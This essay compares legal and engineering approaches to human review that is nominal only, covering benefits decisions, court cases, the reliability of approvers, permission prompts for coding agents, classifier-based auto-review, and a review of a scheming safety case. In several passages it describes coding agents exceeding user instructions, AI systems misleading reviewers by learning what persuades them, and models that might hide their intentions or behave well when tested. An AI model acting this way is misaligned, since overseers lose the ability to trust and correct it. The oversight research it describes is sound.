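Kazim and Tomlinson expect harmful automation bias to be subtle and gradual, and to show up more clearly in data on decision patterns than in anything an official admits. Those data help a claimant only if the government collects them in enough detail and publishes them. Even then, the claimant would need to know the system's error rate to interpret them.

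A court can't simply presume that officials defer to machines either. Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which a total of 2,854 participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. Each participant saw a written evaluation and a numerical prediction of the teacher's performance. The researchers told some that the number came from an algorithm and others that it came from a person. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the person. In the third experiment, which used civil servants shortly after a scandal over an algorithm that flagged benefit claimants, they were less likely to follow the algorithm. In the second experiment, however, participants deferred selectively, relying more on a low score when the teacher had a traditionally Moroccan name.

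Claimants may do better with an argument that doesn't depend on proving how the reviewer thought. If a claimant sent in proof that a tenancy had ended and the refusal takes no account of it, the claimant can argue that the official ignored a relevant consideration. Kazim and Tomlinson point out that the court can then decide the case without asking whether automation bias caused the omission. This works only for errors the claimant can see. If a reviewer mentions every document but relies on the score to interpret them, the claimant has no such omission to point to.

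Claimants can also use information requests. Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines uses and abuses of AI in public law* (2026) summarises *Hurfurt*, a 2026 tribunal case involving the UK's benefits department. The tribunal found a strong public interest in disclosure even though the decision was not fully automated, and it considered the department's privacy notice inadequate. This is encouraging for claimants because most nominal review happens in systems that officially have a human decision-maker.

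Sales would go further and adapt court procedure. He suggests that the duty of candour should apply before a case begins, and that judges should extend the time limit more readily. Where there are signs of a systemic problem, he would have the authority explain how its system works, because it holds the information. A court could also draw conclusions against a party that fails to call a witness who could explain the facts. These changes would help with nominal review for much the same reason as Colorado's presumption, but they are still proposals, so claimants can't rely on them yet.

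### Was there a decision at all?

An Australian tax case raised a more basic problem. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The official handling the request, Ian Celantano, entered some information into a template, and the software produced a letter that he did not read before it went out. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including interest, by the end of January. Pintarich borrowed money from a bank, which had seen the letter, and paid on time.

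The tax office later said it had sent the letter in error and asked for most of the remaining interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and couldn't use it again. He lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, 2018). All three judges thought his reading of the letter was the natural one, but the majority held that a decision requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had never reached a conclusion about the interest, and had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

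Justice Duncan Kerr disagreed. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because agencies now make many decisions without human thought. In his view, the court should ask whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, gets back with a mistake in it and signs without checking. He thought the agency should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to what its official was thinking.

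The majority thought the situation was unlikely to arise often, but Kerr doubted this because automated and human decisions were becoming closely linked. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal because the appeal had too little prospect of success. The article described the debate over what counts as a decision as intellectually interesting but of no practical help in running a modern tax system.

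Taken literally, the majority's test could mean that a nominal review produces no decision. That would help a claimant who has been refused, because the agency would still have to decide the claim. But it would put at risk a claimant who has received a grant and spent the money, because the agency could later say that nobody had really decided to pay. The agency would also control most of the evidence about what its official was thinking.

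The ruling probably doesn't go that far. Celantano gave no thought to cancelling the interest and didn't know that the letter dealt with it. But a reviewer who clicks "approve" on a refusal intends to refuse the claim, and a court could treat that as a conclusion, however little work the reviewer did. Most nominal approvals would then count as decisions, but flawed ones that a court can set aside. Kerr's approach reaches the same result more directly and is fairer to people who rely on official letters.

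A legislature can remove this doubt by openly authorising automation. Kerr mentions Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decisions as the agency's own. Such a provision settles who made the decision, but it doesn't give the person affected any human judgement.

### Setting the decision aside

When a claimant wins, the court usually sets the decision aside ("quashes" it) and sends the case back to the authority. The court's role in judicial review is limited, so when it finds a fault in how the official decided, it leaves the official to decide again properly.

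When review is nominal, this remedy can be close to useless because, like a right to a second human review, it does not change the process that produced the error. Suppose the agency's reviewers catch 20% of wrong recommendations, and a court sends back a wrongful refusal that one of them approved. If another reviewer sees the same recommendation on the same screen and has the same two minutes to decide, the claimant has roughly an 80% chance of a second wrongful refusal. The chance may be lower because people take more care over a case that has just been to court, or higher if the new reviewer knows the first outcome.

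An agency may not have to wait for a court to set aside an invalid decision. Kerr refers to an earlier Australian case, *Bhardwaj* (2002), which established that a decision-maker can in some circumstances treat a legally invalid decision as no decision and make it again. An agency that discovers its reviews were only nominal might use that power to reopen refusals, but the power would be dangerous if the agency used it mainly to withdraw approvals.

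### When a new decision would change nothing

Courts can also find a decision unlawful and still refuse a remedy. Sales says they need a good reason to do so. One reason they have accepted is that the remedy would serve no useful purpose, for example because the authority had given adequate reasons for its decision by the time the case reached court.

An agency could defend nominal review with a similar argument, admitting that the reviewer never opened the file but saying that any careful official would also have refused the claim. That would usually be true, but the claimant may be one of the month's 500 exceptions, and the system's recommendation can't be the evidence that it was right. Before refusing a remedy on this ground, a court should want proof from outside the system, such as payslips that clearly put the claimant over the income limit.

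A 2026 extradition case shows what an independent check can look like. The Crown Prosecution Service had cited court rulings invented by AI. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reported that the prosecutors blamed "human error in the failure to verify the authorities". The Solicitors Journal's *Tobosaru v Romania* reported that the judge still dismissed both appeals against extradition. The false citations came to light before the hearing, and the judge could work out the law from genuine cases. A benefits claimant has no such protection if nobody has looked at the evidence since the system processed it.

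Courts usually resist new reasons that an authority supplies after someone has challenged its decision, particularly if no record from the time supports them. Sales thinks courts should be somewhat more open to later reasons for automated decisions, since a system may be unable to produce an explanation immediately. He would still have courts examine those reasons carefully, especially where the responsible official can't explain the result. When human review is nominal, courts have good cause to be stricter than he suggests, because an agency could otherwise have someone write down, months later, a judgement that nobody made.

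### One ruling and thousands of similar decisions

If a reviewer approved one refusal without reading it, many other claimants have probably been treated the same way. English judicial review mainly deals with individual cases, and Sales notes that the court has no formal process for examining a group of cases that share an algorithm. Judges could use test cases, but each claimant would still have to find out that they had something to challenge.

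A challenge to the whole system faces a different difficulty, because the benefits agency's policy is lawful on paper. It tells a reviewer to consider every claim. In the 2021 case *A*, the Supreme Court held that judges should ask whether officials can operate a policy lawfully, or whether its requirements will clearly lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. The claimant's best evidence would be the 20% catch rate, but the Court was wary of using statistics to decide whether a risk of unfairness is acceptable, and thought courts poorly equipped to do so. A claimant might have a stronger case if a staffing rule allowed two minutes for a file that takes ten to read, because the problem would then be visible in the agency's own instructions.

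Even when a claimant wins, the court might not order the agency to reopen past decisions. Sales finds it difficult to identify a case in which a court granted a remedy that it expected to cause chaos, although judges have said that the prospect of chaos would not stop them from applying the law. He knows of several cases in which disruption helped to justify refusing a remedy. He suggests that courts may need to devise orders that do justice to the claimant, give the authority time to repair its system and avoid scrapping one that is expensive and generally effective. Such an order would suit an agency whose system is right 95% of the time, but nobody would yet have read the files of the people it had already wrongly refused.

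## How does AI safety deal with an approver who cannot be relied on?

Courts mostly review a decision after it has caused harm, whereas engineers who build safety-critical systems assume in advance that every part, including the people, will sometimes fail. They ask how often a valve sticks, under what conditions, what else tends to fail at the same time, and how the plant responds. Nuclear engineers have asked similar questions about control-room operators for decades, and some AI safety researchers now ask them about the people who approve a machine's actions.

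In the imaginary benefits agency, a reviewer who catches 40% of wrong recommendations is a safeguard with a 60% failure rate. Knowing this rate lets the agency work out how much protection the review provides. But unlike a valve, which doesn't stick more often because the pump next to it has been reliable, people tend to check a machine less when it is usually right. A failure rate measured in one office may therefore not hold in another, or in the same office a year later.

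### When a system should ask a person

In "learning to defer", a branch of machine learning, a system decides some cases itself and passes the others to a human expert. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the basic rule, which they trace to work by Chow in 1970. The system should hand over case x when

S(x) ≥ H(x) + c

S(x) is the expected loss if the system decides the case, H(x) is the expected loss if the human does, and c is the cost of asking the human. An expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do.

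Suppose a wrong decision by the benefits agency does £300 of harm on average and a review costs £6 of staff time. The system has a 10% chance of being wrong about a particular claim, so accepting its recommendation without review has an expected loss of £30. The agency assumes that its reviewers correct 80% of wrong recommendations and wrongly change 1% of right ones, but seeded tests show that they correct 40% and wrongly change 3%, like the reviewer in the earlier example.

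| | Reviewer as assumed | Reviewer as measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the decision is wrong after review | 2.9% | 8.7% |
| Expected loss from errors | £8.70 | £26.10 |
| Expected loss plus the cost of asking | £14.70 | £32.10 |
| Expected loss if the system decides alone | £30.00 | £30.00 |

The agency should ask a reviewer under the assumed figures but not under the measured ones. If the reviewer performs as assumed, asking saves money on average once the system's chance of error exceeds about 3.7%, but the threshold for the real reviewer is about 11.6%. An agency that never tests its reviewers would send them every claim between those two thresholds and, on average, lose money on each. If reviewers approve everything, H(x) equals S(x), so asking costs £6 and gains nothing.

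The rule covers only losses that someone has quantified. If the agency also wants a reviewer to hear the claimant or give reasons, it must either include a value for those things in the rule or require a human on separate grounds.

The burden of asking a reviewer can also change during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a paper on language models that consult a limited number of experts, ties that burden to the length of the queue. One more file causes little delay when a reviewer is idle. When 40 files are waiting, it delays all the claims behind it, so the system should ask only when a human would help enough to justify the delay.

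### Reviewers who tire

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) states that most deferral methods treat the human's accuracy as fixed. It cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how an expert's accuracy changes over a session and sends the expert fewer cases when it drops. They tested it on an image-labelling task with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. The human and machine together were 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than under a fixed rule. Most of the gain came from accounting for when the expert usually tires. Hiding the expert's recent results from the system lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, although those results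 mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. An office might therefore get much of the benefit by scheduling fewer cases for the times when reviewers usually tire.

The method is difficult to use in practice because someone has to tell the system whether the human was right, and a benefits agency knows this only for seeded cases and re-decided ones. A system that has almost stopped querying the human also can't detect when the human has become reliable again, so Mou and colleagues suggest that it still query them occasionally.

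*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, June 2026) models how approval requests themselves wear out the reviewer. Turan compiled 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, deliberately including many hard cases. A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and can run commands on the user's computer. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as requiring a block. Each action was scored for risk from 0 to 100, by fixed rules in clear cases and by a language model in the rest. Actions that scored below a chosen threshold went ahead, and the others went to a simulated reviewer.

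The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, it reaches 20% at the 65th review. Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of requests to send to the reviewer so that the fewest dangerous actions got through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
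|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the guard sends too few actions for review, dangerous ones go ahead unchecked, but if it sends too many, the reviewer is exhausted by the time the dangerous ones arrive. Turan points out that this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so the simulation doesn't prove that real people behave this way. The percentages also depend on one person's labels. When three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

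Nobody should copy the 64% into a policy, but the table is also useful for comparing remedies. Raising the reviewer's capacity from 10 to 50 reduces the dangerous actions that get through by 30 points or more, while choosing the best share of requests reduces them by 13 to 17. If the model is roughly right, hiring more reviewers or giving them breaks could help more than fine-tuning the threshold. Adding capacity this way may be impossible where machines produce work much faster than people can read it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, includes oversight that becomes overloaded faster than humans can intervene in its list of failures to plan for.

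### How people answer coding agents

Coding agents provide some of the best current evidence on nominal review, because they ask for permission constantly and keep records. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users approve them without reading. Users also reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they don't agree to everything.

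A test that planted dangerous commands among permission requests is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and, in each tester's session, replaced one permission request with the text of a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than track the same person as they tire. The results still suggest that Turan's model, which starts reviewers at 100%, overrates them. Testers may also have been less careful than real users, because none of their own files were at risk.

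Even careful reviewers often approve some actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who did not. The survey cannot establish why, but it gives little support to the idea that warning people about the risks is enough.

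Many users stop the approval requests altogether. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder, describes an Anthropic analysis which found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening, which could be a better use of their attention.

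*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often automatic approval ends well.

Users might be asked for approval less often if they set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants were asked to approve each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some first chose "allow", "ask" or "never"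 for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

The people with rules blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions than those who approved each action, by 20 percentage points. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, a human had approved 133. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but in this study people did not give better answers when they had fewer requests. Yan compared three complete designs, so it is hard to say what caused the difference.

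A system that learns from past approvals could make the problem of an unreliable approver worse. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference. If an agent treats 50 approvals from a tired reviewer as permission for the 51st action, it turns nominal review into a rule for later actions.

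### Machines that approve instead

The developers have responded by taking many of these decisions away from the user. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its Claude apps. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, now checks those that could do real damage. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test (937 of 1,053) and did equally well late in a session.

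Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes.

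OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act without permission. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that decides whether Codex may act outside it. In their illustration from use within OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The second agent reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. The product's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, describes the arrangement as a change of reviewer, not a grant of permission.

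The automated reviewer approves about 99% of what it reviews, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's human users. Yet it denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent was too eager. The two products and their tests differ, so the figures can't show whether people or machines review better, but they confirm that an approval rate is a poor measure of review quality.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that the second agent offers no guarantee and does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. The developers also have a commercial interest in interrupting their customers less. Anthropic's comparison is still hard to dismiss, because a catch rate of 13.6% leaves much room for improvement. It supports replacing a tired person who approves shell commands (typed instructions to a computer), but it doesn't show that a classifier could judge whether a benefits claimant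 had a good reason for applying late.

### AI that helps people check AI

Another approach leaves the decision with the human and uses software to make checking easier. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to review code because coding agents produce more of it than people can check thoroughly. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends the deferral rule to experts who can receive advice. It shows that advice is worth requesting only if it reduces the expert's expected loss by more than the penalty for requesting it, so even accurate warnings are not worth requesting if the reviewer ignores them.

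*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless by themselves. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to object.

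Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens. Those who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth screen assembled the same facts as the log into a statement of what the action would do, and its users approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

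The difference between the last two screens could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. The improvement over the ordinary prompt is much larger. This improvement contrasts with the studies in which explanations did not help people use predictions, perhaps because these reviewers received facts they could check against an instruction. They also took 33 seconds instead of 16 and approved slightly fewer of the safe requests.

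Everything on the fourth screen depends on the software that traces where a file came from. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2% of violations, and the reviewer never sees the ones it misses.

A second check adds much less than it seems to if it misses the same cases as the first. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss exactly the same errors. Anthropic's test gives an unusually direct measurement of this overlap. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. At their average rate they would have refused about 16, so they seem to have done worse than usual on the commands auto mode missed. Having the testers check everything after auto mode would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

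Two AI systems may share even more errors, particularly if one company trained both on similar data. Anthropic tries to keep its classifier independent by hiding the agent's explanations from it, so that the agent cannot persuade it. This does not protect against a misunderstanding that both models learned in training. The benefits agency would have the same problem if it trained a second system on the same past decisions that caused the first one's errors.

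A system is therefore best paired with a person who has different information, and even then the way they share the work matters. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a case in which the system has one relevant fact and the person has another. Suppose a payment is due if exactly one of two parents has a job, and the system has data on one parent while the official knows only about the other. Either alone can only guess, so passing the case from one to the other gets at most half the decisions right. If the official instead enters what they know into the system, it can decide every case correctly.

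### A safety case that relied on oversight

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have them.

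The requirement for stealth depends on the claim that people under a company's ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found no real evidence for this claim in the safety case. Their counter-examples are accidents. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers. In both cases, access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks were enough to cause severe harm without stealth.

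Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers use as the financial threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's is above it, at an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, and one good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

Barrett and colleagues also object to the safety case's reliance on human oversight, because it doesn't specify what the oversight consists of in practice. The safety case compares AI systems to employees, but the systems can work faster and on a larger scale, produce more than people can realistically review, and make the same mistake in many places at once. Reviewers are subject to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure, and a model's output can manipulate them. To answer these objections, a developer would have to publish the kind of figures the benefits agency needs: how many outputs each reviewer sees,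 how long they have, and what share of planted problems they catch.

The six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months and had little contact with Google DeepMind, so the company may have had evidence they did not see. They praised it for publishing a clear argument and including some objections to it, but could not tell whether it had used the document to decide on the model's release. Their criticism of the argument does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

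### The safe state

Because a system will eventually need a competent human and not get one, engineers choose a safe state that it can reach without help and that is less dangerous than carrying on. In automated driving this is called the minimal risk condition, and it is usually a stable stop. A car that still depends on its driver first asks them to take over. If they don't respond, it can slow down, switch on its hazard lights and stop, preferably out of traffic. A more highly automated car has to reach the minimal risk condition without relying on anyone to take over. Stopping carries some risk, especially in a fast lane, but it is normally safer than driving on.

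Claude Code has a simple fallback. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the process instead. Ending the process is reasonable for most programming, because developers keep earlier versions of their files, but it is less safe when the agent is halfway through moving a database.

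A whole organisation can also retreat to a safer condition. If an AI developer finds that its model has taken unintended actions on real websites during internal tests, the developer can cut off live internet access for all such tests until it has found the cause. Unlike telling staff to watch more closely, this does not depend on anyone noticing the next unintended action. The developer can do this because postponing or redesigning an internal test does not deprive anyone outside the organisation of something they need.

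An office can seldom stop work safely, because delay affects the people waiting for its decisions. If the benefits agency stops work on a new claim, the claimant goes without money just as if it had refused. Paying everyone would avoid that harm but give money to people who don't qualify. With an existing claim, the agency can at least keep paying the old amount until someone competent reviews the file. When social workers receive a report about a child, neither leaving the child at home nor removing them is a safe default.

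The agency therefore has to choose a default for each kind of decision, and the best one is often the easiest to undo. A temporary payment is usually easier to reverse than an eviction, although Robodebt showed how much harm a government can do when it claims money back.

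## Where do administrative law and AI safety differ on human review?

Suppose the benefits agency's system recommends refusing a claim because the claimant earns too much. A reviewer approves the refusal after 20 seconds without opening the payslips, and the agency sends the claimant a letter. A judge and a safety engineer could both fault this review, but they would look at different things.

| | Judge | Safety engineer |
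|---|---|---|
| What they judge | Whether an official lawfully decided this claim | How many wrong recommendations get past the reviewers |
| What they presume | The official acted properly, unless evidence suggests otherwise | Reviewers are unreliable until someone has measured them |
| What counts as evidence | The file, and reasons from the time of the decision | Catch rates from seeded cases and re-decisions |
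| When they act | After the claimant complains | Before the system causes harm, and at intervals afterwards |
| What they can do | Set the refusal aside and order a new decision | Put the system into a safe state |

If tests show that reviewers catch only 20% of wrong recommendations, an engineer can restrict the system to protect future claimants. This may not help a claimant who has already been refused, because nobody has to reopen that refusal. A court can order a new decision for that claimant, but it will usually leave the other refusals alone.

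### What 20 seconds can prove

An American asylum case shows how far judges will go in presuming that officials did their job properly. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), a man from Lebanon challenged a one-line decision by a single member of the Board of Immigration Appeals rejecting his appeal. A newspaper reported that the member decided over 50 cases that day, or about one every ten minutes. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that nobody could have reviewed the hearing record in ten minutes, but refused to infer "from these numbers alone" that the required review was not taking place. It pointed out that courts issue one-line decisions too, and added that evidence of systemic violations would make "a different case".

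A safety engineer would need much less persuading than the court, because the check can't work as described if nobody could read the record in the time available. The court has some reason for caution, though, since some appeals fail on a point that is obvious from the first page. A reviewer could decide the benefits claim in 20 seconds, for example, if the claimant's own form gives an income above the limit.

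The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, did intervene in *Smriko*, calling it arbitrary and capricious for a board member to issue a one-line decision in an appeal that depended on the meaning of a statute. But judges can tell from the case papers that an appeal needed a fuller answer, not whether anyone read those papers.

Engineers avoid the problem by not asking whether a particular official was careless. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) uses a method called STPA to analyse Avola, a tool that supports caseworkers' decisions. STPA traces how people and machines can together produce a loss. In one hypothetical scenario, out-of-date records cause an automatic check to fail and the caseworker misses the error. The analysis attributes the miss to the organisation's excessive trust in legal automation. An agency could act on that finding without accusing any caseworker,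 but a claimant couldn't use it to prove what happened in their own case.

### A correct decision that nobody made

Now suppose the payslips show that the claimant really does earn too much. The refusal is correct, but the reviewer did not know that.

An engineer who counts only wrong outcomes would find no problem with this refusal. A good engineer would still record that the check failed, then repair the check and leave the refusal in place. A judge might find the refusal itself unlawful because the official never exercised the power to decide, even if the judge then saw no point in ordering a new decision.

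The best argument for the engineer is that a new decision would only give the claimant a second letter with the same answer. At ten minutes each, re-deciding the month's 9,500 correct cases would take nearly 1,600 hours and change no outcomes. Reviewers could spend that time on the claims where the system is most likely to be wrong. Judging a decision by the thought behind it could also encourage the agency to produce signs of thought, such as longer reasons, instead of reducing errors.

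However, this argument assumes that someone knows the refusal is correct. In *Albathani*, the judges examined the record themselves before saying that any lapse by the board member would have been harmless. If nobody has read the payslips, the agency can say only that its system is usually right.

A system's overall accuracy is especially weak reassurance for people who complain. If 5% of the refusals that no reviewer read are wrong, and people are ten times as likely to challenge a wrong refusal as a correct one, about a third of the challenged refusals will be wrong. A judge who relied on the system's 95% accuracy would badly underestimate the chance that the person in court had a good case.

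The best case for the legal view holds even when the answer is known to be right. A student whose teacher marks an essay without reading it has a fair complaint, even if the mark is the one the essay deserved. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) similarly notes that people may value individualised justice for moral reasons and for its legitimacy, as well as for accuracy. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) list accountability and empathy alongside error correction as purposes of human oversight. In their example, a teacher talks to a student who keeps doing badly and learns of a reason that the marks don't show, such as caring for siblings.

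Empathy can change the result when an official must judge whether a claimant had a good reason for applying late, but not when the only question is whether an income exceeds a fixed limit. Careful officials may disagree about whether a reason is good, so there may be no single correct answer for the system to find, and the law leaves the choice to the official.

The engineer therefore has the better argument about calculations, provided that someone has checked the result against evidence from outside the system. The judge has the better argument about questions of judgement, which can arise in the same benefits claim as a calculation.

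### Was the reviewer responsible?

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) draw on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to define effective oversight. They treat reducing risk as its main purpose. In their view, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet the four conditions behind the EDPS's checklist: power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control includes the ability to stay focused on the task.

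The first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The reviewer in the 20-second case had the power to change the refusal but did not know what the payslips said, so by this definition the reviewer was neither effective nor morally responsible for the outcome.

Excusing a reviewer who did not open the file seems right if the agency allowed too little time to do so. The managers who set the workload had the power, knowledge and control to prevent the problem, and the definition allows several people to share responsibility. Excusing the reviewer seems wrong if they had enough time but chose not to look, because they could then use their ignorance as an excuse. The obvious fix is to hold the reviewer responsible for that choice, because they knew they could open the file.

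Sterz and colleagues' definition of effective oversight also covers cases where nobody has time to deliberate, such as when a supervisor hits the stop button by reflex because a factory robot is about to injure someone. Requiring written reasons would be absurd there. They leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting, so an agency would still need to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch.

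*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds ideas from the study of work to the four conditions, suggesting that a motivating and satisfying job could make fitting intentions more likely. At the benefits agency, a reviewer who spends all day clicking "approve" may therefore need changes to the job more than another course on automation bias.

### When the system misleads its reviewer

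Administrative lawyers mostly worry that officials and institutions may be careless or biased, or may exceed their powers. They have long experience overseeing bodies that know more than their overseers and may not share their aims. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) argues that people overseeing advanced AI face a similar problem. Judges who can't assess an agency's technical conclusions can still check whether it considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a plausible story invented afterwards.

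In administrative law, a court checks an expert agency. AI safety researchers also have to consider whether the system misleads the official who is supposed to check it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of a system that refuses a benefit and cites evidence that isn't in the record. A conscientious reviewer could spend 20 minutes on such an explanation and still approve the wrong outcome.

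A system can become misleading without any intention to deceive. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, warns that an AI agent trained to get approval "has learned the supervisor, not the task". If the benefits agency retrains its system on past approvals, and reviewers tend to approve refusals that come with confident explanations, the system could learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. A model that deliberately concealed its aims would be even harder to catch, because it might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

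This affects the evidence that both judges and engineers use. Detailed reasons on file may come from the system and show only what persuaded the reviewer. A seeded case may also be too easy if someone changed "grant" to "refuse" by hand without adding a persuasive explanation like the one the system would write. The agency has to include misleading output in the test to measure how well reviewers resist it.

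Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as an approval that would have been given regardless of its content. He wants each important choice to come with a statement of what would have changed it, so that a rubber stamp can be told from a real decision. Suppose a system recommends refusing a claim. In its record, the claimant's income is £1,400 a month, the limit is £1,300, and there is a statement that the system would have recommended a grant below the limit. The agency can run the claim again with an income of £1,250. If the system still recommends refusal, the record may have left out a reason, or the system may be unstable. As a control, the agency can change a detail that should make no difference, such as the claimant's phone number.

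Rerunning an algorithm's recommendation with one fact changed, such as the claimant's income, gives judges a kind of evidence they have never had about officials, whose decisions can't be rerun this way. A successful test shows that the stated reason predicts the recommendation. It doesn't show that the income figure was correct or that the human reviewer thought about the claim.

### What each field could borrow

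Courts and engineers can keep their different presumptions because they use them for different purposes. A judge can presume that a particular official acted properly, while the people designing the office assume that some officials will act improperly. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka called this kind of design institutionalised distrust, and argued that it gives people good reason to trust a democracy. Elections, courts and the separation of powers all limit the damage a bad office-holder can do.

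The same idea can apply to human reviewers, who may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. An agency could publish evidence that its reviewers catch errors, let claimants challenge their decisions, and rotate the outside auditors so they don't become too friendly with the office. These measures can conflict, since a new auditor is more independent but knows less about the system.

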